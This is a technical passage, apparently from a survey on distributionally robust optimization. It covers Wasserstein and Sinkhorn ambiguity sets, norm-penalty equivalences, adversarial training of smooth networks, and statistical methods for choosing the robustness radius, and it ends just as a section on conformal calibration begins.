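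Solving the robust problem may not change the decision. A newsvendor who buys $q$ papers at 0.1 each and sells them at 1 has the loss $\max(-0.9q,\;0.1q-z)$ when demand is $z$, and its slopes in $z$ are 0 and −1 for every $q$. If demand could be any real number, the worst case would therefore be the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ for every $q$, and the best order would be the ERM order at every radius. Wang and colleagues leave the $p=1$ Wasserstein method out of their newsvendor experiment for this reason.

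### Linear models and norm penalties

Many statistical losses are smooth and convex, so they are not maxima of a few concave pieces. In a linear model, however, the loss depends on the inputs only through a single number. Suppose each observation has an input vector $v$ and a label $y$, and the model predicts with $w\cdot v$, where $w$ is the weight vector. Assume that the adversary can change the input but not the label, and that the transport distance from $v$ to $v'$ is $\|v'-v\|$.

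By the definition of the dual norm, changing $v$ by $u$ changes $w\cdot v$ by at most $\|w\|_*\|u\|$. Suppose that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in $w\cdot v$. With $p=1$, the average distance moved is at most $\varepsilon$, so for every $P$ in the ball

$$E_P[\ell]\;\le\;E_{\hat P_N}[\ell]+\varepsilon L\|w\|_* .$$

For the absolute error $|y-w\cdot v|$, where $L=1$, the bound is exact. The adversary attains it by moving every input a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error fastest. DRO then amounts to ordinary training with a norm penalty, and the way the adversary measures changes to the inputs determines which norm:

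| Size of a change to the input | Norm in the penalty | Penalty for $w=(3,-4)$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any coordinate | Sum of absolute weights | 0.7 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 0.4 |

The formula also holds for the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot v})$ with labels $\pm1$, but no distribution attains the bound. The slope of this loss approaches 1 only for badly wrong predictions and never reaches it, so the adversary can get close to the bound only by moving a tiny share of the data extremely far. Logistic regression with a norm penalty, a standard and well-behaved method, therefore solves a robust problem whose near-worst cases contain inputs very far from the data.

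For squared loss, we need $p=2$ to keep the worst case finite. Let $r_i=y_i-w\cdot v_i$ be the prediction errors on the data. The root mean square obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\sqrt{E_P[(Y-w\cdot V)^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

The adversary achieves equality by scaling up every error by the same factor, just as it multiplied every observation by 1.183 when the loss was $z^2$. If the size of a change is measured by its largest coordinate, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of absolute weights, and minimizing the right side is the square-root lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) established this equivalence and a similar one for regularized logistic regression in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. The radius is the penalty weight, so a statistical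 rule for choosing either one also applies to the other.

If the adversary could also change the label in a regression problem, and distance were measured jointly over features and label, the vector $(w,-1)$ would replace $w$ in the penalty. For the Euclidean norm, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{\|w\|^2+1}$, which is nearly flat around zero and so shrinks small weights much less. The difference can be greater in classification. Flipping the label of an example with margin $m=y\,w\cdot v$ raises the logistic loss by exactly $m$. If a flip adds a fixed, finite distance, the adversary may therefore prefer to flip the examples that the model classifies most confidently, in which case the simple penalty underestimates the worst case.

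The derivation also assumes that inputs can be any vector. When inputs have a limited range, as pixel intensities do, and the limits stop the adversary from moving far enough, the penalty is only an upper bound. This happened with the loss $\max(z-6,0)$, whose worst case fell from 0.5 to 0.4 once outcomes could not exceed 10.

Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, whose journal version appeared in 2026, extend the equivalence to more losses and transport costs. Earlier proofs usually bound the slope of the loss between every pair of points. Since all the mass starts at observations, Chu and colleagues need to bound only the slopes of lines that start there. If $L$ is such a bound for $\psi$ and the loss is $\psi^p$ (with $\psi\ge0$ when $p>1$), the worst case is at most

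$$\Big(\big(E_{\hat P_N}[\ell]\big)^{1/p}+L\varepsilon\Big)^p .$$

For $p=1$, equality holds if, for every observation, there are points at least $\varepsilon$ away for which the slope of the connecting line is arbitrarily close to $L$. For larger $p$, the condition requires these points to be at a specific distance from each observation, proportional to that observation's value of $\psi$.

One example is a loss that is 0 up to $z=-1$, rises with slope ½ until it reaches 1 at $z=1$, and stays at 1 after that. If the only observation is at −3, the adversary has to move mass across a flat stretch before the loss rises. It gains most per unit of distance by moving mass to 1, which raises the loss by 1 over a distance of 4. The worst-case expected loss is therefore $\varepsilon/4$ for $\varepsilon\le4$, while a bound based on the steepest slope is $\varepsilon/2$. The loss is not convex, so proofs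 that require convexity do not apply.

The extension also allows transport costs that hold some inputs fixed. If the adversary can change a person's recorded income but not their age, the penalty applies to the weight on income but not to the weight on age. Chu and colleagues leave open how to compute $L$ efficiently in general, which makes their result harder to apply to models without such a simple structure.

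### Neural networks at a fixed price

A neural network's loss usually has many local maxima as a function of the input. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(t,0)$ and so have a kink at zero. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that finding the worst perturbation for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore use smooth units and give up control over the radius.

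Let the transport cost be half the squared Euclidean distance, and suppose the loss has smoothness constant $L$ in its input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Unlike the $L$ for linear models, this constant limits the curvature of the loss, not its slope. Charging $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost subtracts a curvature of $\lambda$ in every direction. If $\lambda>L$, the function

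$$\ell(\theta;z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-z_i\|^2$$

is strongly concave in $z$ for every parameter vector $\theta$. It then has a single maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. The training algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw an observation $z_i$ at random.
2. Start at $z_i$ and run gradient ascent on the penalized loss to find the perturbed point $\hat z_i$.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$ using the loss at $\hat z_i$.

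The last step needs no correction for how $\hat z_i$ depends on $\theta$, because at a maximum, moving $\hat z_i$ has no first-order effect. For non-convex losses, Sinha and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, up to an error that depends on how accurately the second step finds the maximum. In their implementation, training took five to ten times as long as ERM.

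In this procedure, the perturbations determine the radius, so the user doesn't choose it directly. With the loss $z^2$ and squared transport costs, the running example gave $\lambda=1+\sqrt{7.5}/\varepsilon$, so fixing $\lambda=3$ yields a radius of 1.37 and fixing $\lambda=11$ yields 0.27. Doubling every observation would double the radius for each $\lambda$. For a neural network, the radius also depends on the trained parameters, so a developer who wants a particular radius has to train repeatedly with different values of $\lambda$.

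After training, one can compute the average transport cost of the perturbations, $\hat r=\frac1N\sum_i\frac12\|\hat z_i-z_i\|^2$, and obtain a certificate. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution and $W_c(P,P_0)$ the least average transport cost between $P$ and $P_0$. For losses of bounded size, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{W_c(P,P_0)\le r}E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(z_i)+\delta_N(t)$$

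for all budgets $r$, prices $\lambda$ and parameters $\theta$ at once. The error term $\delta_N(t)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. At $r=\hat r$, the first two terms add up to the average loss on the perturbed training data, which is exactly the worst case over a ball with that budget around the empirical distribution. At other budgets the bound is valid but usually looser.

The guarantee does not cover large shifts. At the maximum, the distance moved equals the size of the loss gradient divided by $\lambda$, so if the gradient never exceeds $G$, the condition $\lambda>L$ keeps every perturbation shorter than $G/L$. The error term grows with the complexity of the model, and Sinha and colleagues admit that it may be too large for security-critical uses. They suggest evaluating the first two terms on test data too, to bound how sensitive the model is around those examples. The smoothness constant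 is also hard to know for a real network, but computing second derivatives at the data points gives an approximate check of the curvature.

They first tested the method on points in a plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. With smooth units, it produced a nearly symmetric boundary, while ERM and a simpler form of adversarial training produced lopsided ones. With ReLUs, their method also produced a lopsided boundary. The certificate was almost tight near the achieved radius, but they left the error term $\delta_N$ out of the comparison.

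On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every method reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test images. All the adversarially trained models were more robust to attacks than ERM, and the model trained with a fixed penalty did best against small perturbations. Even in this case the theory did not fully apply, since the penalized loss was strongly concave at only 98% of the training images. Large perturbations require a lower penalty, at which the guarantee no longer holds, and the method did worse than its competitors against them. The evidence therefore supports the method for perturbations too small to notice, which are also the only ones the theory covers.

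### Replacing the maximum with a log-average

Wang and colleagues avoid the inner maximization by changing the distance. The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which penalizes plans that concentrate the mass from each origin on a few destinations:

$$W_\tau(\hat P_N,P)=\inf_\gamma\Big\{E_\gamma[c(\hat Z,Z)]+\tau\,H(\gamma\mid\hat P_N\otimes\nu)\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the transport cost, $\tau>0$ sets the amount of smoothing, and $H$ is the KL divergence relative to a plan that ignores the origin and spreads mass according to a reference measure $\nu$. The modeller chooses $\nu$, for instance ordinary volume. For a ball of size $r$ in this distance, the dual is

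$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\frac{\lambda\tau}{N}\sum_i\log E_{z\sim\nu}\Big[e^{(\ell(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z))/(\lambda\tau)}\Big]\right\}.$$

The logarithm of an average of exponentials replaces the supremum. As $\tau$ tends to zero, the largest exponent dominates the average, and the formula becomes the Wasserstein dual if $\nu$ covers all possible outcomes. For positive $\tau$, the average can be estimated from random draws, so the loss may have any number of local maxima, but the expectation is infinite if the loss grows too fast.

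Wang and colleagues show that when $c$ is half the squared distance and $\nu$ is ordinary volume, the adversary in effect first replaces each observation with a normal distribution centered on it, with variance $\tau$ in every coordinate. It then reweights the points within each of these distributions, subject to a KL budget that all the observations share. The budget is $\bar r/\tau$, where $\bar r$ is $r$ minus the smallest distance that any distribution can have from the data.

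For the loss $z$ in the running example, the worst-case mean is $2+\sqrt{2\bar r}$. With $\bar r=0.125$ it is 2.5, the same as for a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5. The Wasserstein adversary with squared costs puts all the mass on 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5. The Sinkhorn adversary centres a normal distribution on each of these points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 if $\tau=0.04$.

The computation is easier, but the worst-case distribution has positive density everywhere that $\nu$ does. If the reference measure $\nu$ is ordinary volume or a normal distribution, the worst case covers the whole input space. The empirical distribution is not in the ball, since a distribution on a few isolated points has no density. The smallest nonempty ball contains only the blurred data, so shrinking the ball does not recover ERM.

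Wang and colleagues regard a continuous worst case as more realistic than one supported on a few points because many real quantities have continuous distributions. This argument is good for product demand but weaker for images. A handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel typically moves it a distance of about $0.1\sqrt{784}=2.8$, while the images have an average length of 9.2. This noise is present before the adversary does anything to increase the loss. A reference measure concentrated near the data would avoid it, but constructing one would require a good model of the data.

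Sampling introduces a bias because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. Wang and colleagues control this bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, as Levy and colleagues did for divergence balls. For a fixed $\lambda$ and a convex, bounded loss that varies at a limited rate with the parameters, getting within $\delta$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ samples, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches ordinary training and doesn't depend on $N$. A bisection search then finds $\lambda$. A very small $\tau$ would bring back the original difficulty in another form, because a few rare points with high loss would dominate the average and random draws would mostly miss them.

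In newsvendor experiments with 10, 30 and 100 observations and three demand distributions, Sinkhorn DRO performed best on new data in every setting, while KL-DRO sometimes did worse than ERM. Sinkhorn DRO also beat Wasserstein DRO in portfolio problems. For image classification, Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network and then perturbed the test data. Error rates rose more slowly under Sinkhorn DRO than under the other methods on all four data sets. Part of that advantage may come from the solver, since the Wasserstein models were trained with gradient heuristics that, according to the paper, did not produce satisfactory classifiers. Sinkhorn DRO also has an extra parameter to tune, $\tau$, which the researchers chose by cross-validation in the newsvendor and portfolio experiments.

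### Algorithms for larger and constrained problems

A general-purpose solver can handle the finite convex programs, but they become unwieldy when there are many observations. In *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric*, Luo and Mehrotra (2017) treat the dual as a problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each place the adversary might move an observation. A cutting-surface algorithm starts with a few of these constraints, solves the reduced problem, searches for a constraint that the solution violates, adds it, and then repeats. On robust logistic regression, the algorithm typically needed 20 to 50 searches to reach five-digit precision. Each search requires maximizing over outcomes, so the method is practical only when that maximization is practical.

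The same dependence remains when data arrive one at a time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between finding a worst-case distribution for the current decision and taking a gradient step against it. The algorithm's convergence bound has a separate term for errors in the worst-case distribution.

Other recent algorithms work with smoothed problems. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses a stochastic Frank–Wolfe method, which handles constraints on the decision by minimizing a linear function over the permitted set at each step. This often takes less computation than projecting back onto the set after an ordinary gradient step. The convergence proof requires the robust objective to be smooth, and the bound on the multiplier $\lambda$ requires the loss to be bounded.

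Wang (2025) points out in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that analyses of Sinkhorn DRO commonly require boundedness. He works with the adversary's original problem instead of its dual, and his sampling algorithms return the worst-case distribution along with the decision, so a user can draw stress-test scenarios from that distribution.

In control engineering, the smoothed problem can even be convex without sampling. In *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) consider a linear system with quadratic costs and random disturbances, and restrict the controller to linear policies. They solve the Sinkhorn-robust problem by convex programming, including safety constraints that must hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set, and demonstrate the method on trajectory planning.

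## Choosing the radius to cover sampling error

When the decision will face the distribution that generated the data, the radius only has to protect against an unrepresentative sample. If the radius is too small, the robust value can fall below the true expected loss, as the average loss on the data can. If it is too large, the decision guards against distributions that the data make implausible. The simplest rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, but a much smaller ball often gives similar protection.

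### Containing the true distribution

Let $\beta$ be an acceptable probability of failure, such as 5%. If the ball $\mathcal P$ contains the true distribution $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, then with at least that probability

$$E_P[\ell(x,Z)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}E_Q[\ell(x,Z)]\quad\text{for every decision }x,$$

because $P$ is one of the distributions in the supremum. The inequality holds for all decisions at once, so it also holds for a decision that someone picked by looking at the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the optimal value of the robust problem a certificate, since it is an upper confidence bound on the loss that the robust decision will incur on new data.

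To find a sufficient radius, they use a theorem by Fournier and Guillin on how quickly an empirical distribution approaches the true one. Results of this kind go by the name of measure concentration. For outcomes with $m$ numerical coordinates ($m\neq2$) and $\varepsilon\le1$, the theorem gives

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P,\hat P_N)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;c_1\,e^{-c_2N\varepsilon^{\max(m,2)}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $m$ and on the tails of $P$. Setting the right side equal to $\beta$ and solving for the radius yields

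$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

Halving this radius takes four times as much data with one coordinate and $2^m$ times as much with $m>2$ coordinates, which is 1,024 times for $m=10$. This exponential growth in the data needed as the number of coordinates increases is an example of the curse of dimensionality.

A better proof could improve the constants but not the exponent. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, and distance is the largest change in any coordinate. The points within distance $r$ of one observation fill a volume of at most $(2r)^{10}$, so $r$ must be at least 0.23 for 1,000 observations to cover half the cube. Therefore, wherever the observations lie, at least half of the true distribution's mass must be moved 0.23 or more to reach one. With a million observations, that distance is still 0.117.

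The theorem also requires light tails: the expectation of $e^{\|Z\|^a}$ must be finite for some $a>1$. Even exponentially distributed demand fails this condition.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend using $\varepsilon_N$ in practice. The constants are so conservative that the ball misses the true distribution far less often than $\beta$ allows, and even when it misses, the robust value may still exceed the true loss. The formula also uses only the number of observations, not their values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn value the theory more for showing that the method is consistent. If $\beta$ shrinks with the sample size, for instance as $e^{-\sqrt N}$, the radius still tends to zero and the robust value converges to the true optimum with probability one. This result requires a loss that is upper semicontinuous and grows at most linearly, which rules out $z^2$.

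If outcomes are continuous, the coverage argument fails for KL and $\chi^2$ balls around the empirical distribution, because these balls contain only reweightings of the observed points and so cannot contain the true distribution. One could first smooth the data into a density, but Lam (2016) notes in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this brings new statistical problems, such as choosing the amount of smoothing and estimating a divergence between densities.

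### Covering one expected loss

A divergence ball can cover the true distribution when there are only $k$ possible outcomes and the nominal distribution consists of their observed frequencies. For $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, $N$ times the divergence between the true probabilities and these frequencies approximately follows a $\chi^2$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. If $q$ is the 95% quantile of that distribution, the ball of radius $\rho=q/N$ contains the true distribution in about 95% of large samples.

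This is far more than a single decision needs. With 100 outcomes and 1,000 observations, $q$ is 123.2 and $\rho$ is 0.123. By the variance formula, the worst-case loss then exceeds the average loss by $\sqrt{0.123}=0.35$ standard deviations. The usual 95% confidence interval for an expected loss extends only $1.96/\sqrt{1000}=0.062$ standard deviations from the average. A ball gives the same margin as this interval if $q$ is the 95% quantile for one degree of freedom, 3.84, instead of the quantile for 99.

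The sampling error in 100 frequencies has 99 independent components, since the frequencies must sum to one, and a ball that contains the true distribution has to be large enough for all of them together. The expected loss of a given decision is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so only one component of the error affects it, but the adversary can use the entire radius on that component.

Lam compared the two calibrations in a newsvendor problem with a fixed order of 30, 30 observations of demand and a coverage target of 95%. Demand was exponential with mean 20, rounded to a grid of $k$ values. Over 1,000 simulated samples, the range between the smallest and largest expected loss in the ball with $k-1$ degrees of freedom contained the true expected loss 99.6% of the time for $k=5$, and every time for $k=10$ or more. With one degree of freedom, the range contained it between 94.1% and 95.4%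 of the time for every $k$ he tried. When he repeated the experiment with continuous demand, the range still contained the true expected loss in 91.9% of samples with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50, even though the ball never contains the true distribution in that case.

Owen's theory of empirical likelihood, from 1988, explains how this can happen. Define the likelihood of weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ on the observations as their product, which is largest when they all equal $1/N$. For a candidate value $\mu$ of the expected loss, let

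$$R(\mu)=\max\Big\{\prod_i Nw_i:\ \sum_i w_i\ell_i=\mu,\ \sum_i w_i=1,\ w_i\ge0\Big\}$$

be the relative likelihood of the most favourable weights that produce it. Owen proved that if the losses have a finite positive variance, $-2\log R$ at the true expected loss converges to a $\chi^2$ variable with one degree of freedom. The values of $\mu$ for which $-2\log R(\mu)\le3.84$ therefore form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

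Lam shows that the endpoints of this interval are the smallest and largest expected losses over a ball of radius $3.84/(2N)$ in the divergence $-\frac1N\sum_i\log(Nw_i)$, which is KL divergence with its arguments swapped. So the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same expected loss as the true distribution, not the true distribution itself.

Other smooth divergences give the same result in large samples. If 400 observations were divided equally among the values 0, 1, 2 and 5, the $\chi^2$ radius would be $3.84/400=0.0096$ and the worst-case mean would be $2+1.96\sqrt{3.5/400}=2.18$. Because the interval is two-sided, the true mean exceeds its upper end in about 2.5% of large samples. For an upper bound that fails 5% of the time, Duchi and colleagues use the 90% quantile, 2.71, which lowers the bound to 2.15.

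### Allowing for the choice of decision

The interval from empirical likelihood applies to a decision fixed before anyone sees the data. If the same data are used to choose the decision, the bound should hold for all candidate decisions simultaneously, which requires a larger ball. Lam derives the right size from standard normal variables $G(x)$, one for each decision $x$, where $G(x)$ and $G(x')$ have the same correlation as the losses of $x$ and $x'$. The 95% quantile of the largest $G(x)^2$ over all decisions replaces 3.84, and one can compute it by estimating the correlations from the data.

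How much this adds depends on how differently the decisions respond to the data. Suppose that every decision's loss is, apart from a constant, a linear combination of $q$ uncorrelated quantities, and that all such combinations are available. The largest $G(x)^2$ is then a $\chi^2$ variable with $q$ degrees of freedom, which gives the following margins:

| Uncorrelated quantities | 95% quantile | Margin at $N=1{,}000$, in standard deviations |
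|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 0.135 |
| 99 | 123.2 | 0.351 |

The last row is the coverage radius for 100 outcomes. A decision-maker needs a ball that large only if the available decisions can produce every possible pattern of losses over the outcomes, which is rarely true. Lam's theorem does require the collection of losses to be reasonably simple. This holds if the change in loss is at most the size of the change in the decision times a factor that may depend on the outcome and whose square has a finite expectation.

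Duchi and colleagues avoid the extra margin by bounding a different quantity, the smallest expected loss that any decision could achieve. Their upper bound is the value of the DRO problem, and their lower bound comes from minimizing over both the decision and the distribution. With $\rho=3.84/N$, the interval between the two contains the true minimum in about 95% of large samples if the best decision is unique. The result requires only finite variances, not light tails, and extends to dependent observations if the dependence fades quickly. The chosen decision may have a higher expected loss than the best one, but in smooth problems the difference is usually only of order $1/N$.

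In all these results, the margin shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ regardless of the number of coordinates. This is possible because divergence balls do not depend on where the observations lie. It is less obvious that a small radius can be enough for a Wasserstein ball, which is defined by the distances between points.

### The Wasserstein profile function

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy found a way to choose a Wasserstein radius without covering the true distribution. They require only that the ball contain some distribution under which the truly best decision $x^*$ is optimal. Suppose that the loss is convex and differentiable in the decision. Then $x$ is optimal under $P$ when the expected gradient $E_P[\nabla_x\ell(x,Z)]$ is zero, and the Wasserstein profile function

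$$R_N(x)=\inf_P\Big\{W_2(P,\hat P_N)^2:\ E_P[\nabla_x\ell(x,Z)]=0\Big\}$$

is the squared distance from the data to the nearest distribution that makes $x$ optimal. The recommended $\varepsilon^2$ is the 95% quantile of $R_N(x^*)$.

For the loss $(x-z)^2$, the best decision is the mean of $Z$. Shifting every observation by the same amount gives the data a mean of $\mu$ with the least transport, so $R_N(\mu)=(\bar z-\mu)^2$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. The radius is therefore about 1.96 standard errors. With ten coordinates, by the same argument, $R_N$ is the squared length of the error in the mean vector. If the coordinates are independent and have variance 1, this squared length is distributed as $1/N$ times a $\chi^2$ variable with ten degrees of freedom, so 1,000 observations give $\varepsilon=\sqrt{18.3/1000}=0.135$. Halving this radius takes four times as much data, compared with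 1,024 times for coverage.

For smooth losses in general, Blanchet and colleagues explain that $N R_N(x^*)$ converges in distribution to

$$\sup_{\xi}\Big\{\xi\cdot H-\tfrac14\,E_P\big\|\xi^{\top}D_z\nabla_x\ell(x^*,Z)\big\|_*^2\Big\},$$

where $H$ is a normal vector with mean zero and the same covariance matrix as the gradient $\nabla_x\ell(x^*,Z)$, and $D_z$ denotes the derivative with respect to the data. The vector $H$ represents how far sampling error has pushed the average gradient away from zero. The second term depends on how strongly the gradient responds when observations move. If it responds strongly, small moves are enough to make $x^*$ optimal again, and the radius can be smaller.

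Their tutorial turns this formula into a recipe:

1. Find the ERM decision and compute the gradient of each observation's loss there.
2. Draw normal vectors with the covariance matrix of these gradients, evaluate the formula for each one with averages over the data in place of expectations, and take the 95% quantile $q$ of the results.
3. Solve the DRO problem with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{q/N}$.

The recipe also works for a regression with more inputs than observations, although the limit theorem does not apply there and an explicit upper bound replaces it. For the square-root lasso, whose penalty weight is the radius, with normal errors and $m$ inputs scaled to have a mean square of 1, the prescription is

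$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{2m}\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With 500 observations, 1,000 inputs and $\beta=0.05$, this is about 0.50. Ten times as many inputs would raise it by only 13%. The formula does not contain the variance of the errors, which is hard to estimate when inputs outnumber observations. Statisticians had already arrived at this form of penalty without using DRO, which is some evidence that the profile criterion is sensible.

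### Three rates for the radius

The radius of order $1/N$ that papers often recommend usually differs only in notation from the $N^{-1/2}$ recommended elsewhere. Blanchet and colleagues write $\delta$ for the budget in squared distance, so their $\delta\propto1/N$ means $\varepsilon\propto N^{-1/2}$. An f-divergence also behaves like a squared distance, so $\rho\propto1/N$ produces a margin of order $N^{-1/2}$.

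They distinguish three cases for $p=2$ and smooth convex losses:

- If $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, the robust decision differs from the ERM decision by less than the sampling error, so robustness has no noticeable effect in large samples.
- If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, the robust decision is the ERM decision plus a shift about as large as the sampling error. The shift favours decisions whose loss is less sensitive to changes in the data.
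- If $\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates, and the decision converges to the best one at the slower rate of $\varepsilon$.

Linear regression shows how large the shifts can be. Take ten independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, errors with variance 1, and a true weight vector that is 1 for the first input and 0 for the others. With Euclidean costs for moving inputs, DRO minimizes the root mean square error plus $\varepsilon\|w\|$. In large samples, this pulls the first weight towards zero by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$:

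| | $N=100$ | $N=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the ERM weight | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Shift with $\varepsilon=N^{-1}$ | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Shift with $\varepsilon=N^{-1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Shift with $\varepsilon=N^{-1/10}$ | 0.81 | 0.26 |

The last row uses the coverage rate for ten coordinates. Even with a million observations, the robust estimate would be about 0.74 when the true value is 1, while the ordinary regression estimate would almost always be within 0.003 of it.

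Blanchet and colleagues call the profile radius optimal in the sense that it is the smallest radius for which, with 95% confidence, $x^*$ is among the decisions that are optimal under some distribution in the ball. If the radius shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, that set of decisions collapses to the ERM decision, and if it shrinks more slowly, the set becomes too large to be informative. The profile radius need not give the most accurate decision. With a single input of variance 1, a true weight of 1 and error variance 1, the recipe gives $\varepsilon=1.39/\sqrt N$, which shifts the estimate by 1.39 standard errors and nearly triples its mean squared error.

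The shift can be worthwhile when ERM is unstable. The tutorial describes a simulation with 1,000 data sets of 100 observations each, in which two inputs had a correlation of 0.95 or −0.95. The ERM estimates of the two weights varied widely across the data sets, while the DRO estimates varied much less and were somewhat closer to zero.

### Bounding the loss with a small Wasserstein ball

The profile function is about which decisions are plausible, so it does not by itself guarantee that the robust value exceeds the true loss. For a small radius and $p=2$, Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is approximately

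$$\frac1N\sum_i\ell(x,z_i)+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i\big\|\nabla_z\ell(x,z_i)\big\|_*^2}.$$

The sampling error in the average loss is typically about the standard deviation of the loss divided by $\sqrt N$. A radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ can therefore be enough if this standard deviation is always at most a fixed multiple of the square root in the formula, which measures sensitivity to the data. The loss of a linear model usually satisfies this condition. A loss that is flat near most observations but rises steeply between them may not, because its standard deviation can be large even when the square root is small.

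Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, credit Gao, among others, with proving that such bounds can avoid the curse of dimensionality. They obtain one for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the response, such as the 90th percentile, as a linear function of the inputs. Its loss charges $\alpha$ per unit when the response is above the prediction and $1-\alpha$ when it is below, where $\alpha$ is the quantile level. If the data have a finite moment of some order $s>2$, a radius of

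$$\varepsilon_N=c\,\frac{(\log(2N+1))^{1/s}}{\sqrt N}$$

makes the worst-case loss an upper bound on the true loss for all coefficients simultaneously, with probability at least $1-\beta$. The result holds for finite samples and for every order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance.

The constant $c$ is huge, however. For $m$ inputs, one of its terms is $360\sqrt{m+2}$ times the ratio of the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ to the smaller. With 30 inputs, this term is about 2,036 even for the median, where it is smallest, so the guaranteed radius with 10,000 observations is more than 20. The exponent of $N$ no longer depends on the dimension, but the bound is still useless for choosing a radius at ordinary sample sizes.

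To see what radius is needed, the three researchers simulated a linear model with 30 inputs and between 10 and 10,000 observations, repeating each setting 100 times. They recorded the radius that five-fold cross-validation selected, the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 test points, and the smallest radius at which the robust value exceeded the test loss in at least 95% of trials. All three fell roughly like $N^{-1/2}$, and the candidate radii went no higher than 2. The experiment therefore supports the rate but not the constant. The test was also favourable because the data came from a linear model with normal errors.

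The radius affects the intercept as well as the size of the penalty when $p>1$. Zhang and colleagues prove that DRO then gives the same slopes as quantile regression with a norm penalty but a different intercept, which for quantiles above the median is higher by an amount proportional to the radius. In one simulation with 30 inputs and 50 observations, the correct intercept for the 90th percentile was 6.41. Ordinary quantile regression gave 3.20 on average, the penalized version 4.44, and DRO with $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=N^{-1/2}$ gave 7.21. DRO's intercept was too high, but at this percentile the loss per unit is nine times as large for predicting too low as for predicting too high, and DRO had the lower test loss.

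### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Most practitioners choose the radius by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, solve the DRO problem on four of them for each candidate radius, and measure the loss on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then pick the radius with the lowest average loss. With twenty candidate radii, they must solve the DRO problem 100 times, plus a final time on all the data.

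Cross-validation needs no constants or tail assumptions, and it directly targets performance on new data from the same source. However, it is not designed to find a radius at which the robust value is a reliable upper bound on the expected loss. If the ERM decision does best on the held-out parts, cross-validation chooses a radius of zero. The certificate is then the average training loss, which tends to underestimate the expected loss.

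Each trial solution also uses only 80% of the data, so if the best radius shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, the selected radius will tend to be about 12% too large for the full sample. More seriously, Blanchet and colleagues warn that validation on a single held-out set and leave-one-out validation can both fail to identify the correct model in multivariate regression, however much data there is. They consider it unclear whether the usual small number of folds is adequate for a given sample size.

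A reliable certificate can instead come from the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing from the data with replacement. For each bootstrap sample and candidate radius, we solve the DRO problem and check whether its value exceeds the decision's average loss on the observations that were not drawn. A reasonable choice is the smallest radius that passes this check in 95% of the bootstrap samples. This radius is usually larger than the one with the best average performance, and the 95% is only approximate because bootstrap samples repeat some observations and omit others.

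### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction has a similar aim to a calibrated certificate but does not use a ball. It turns a model's outputs into prediction sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. It scores each case, for example by the size of the prediction error, and uses separate calibration data to find a threshold that future scores will rarely exceed.

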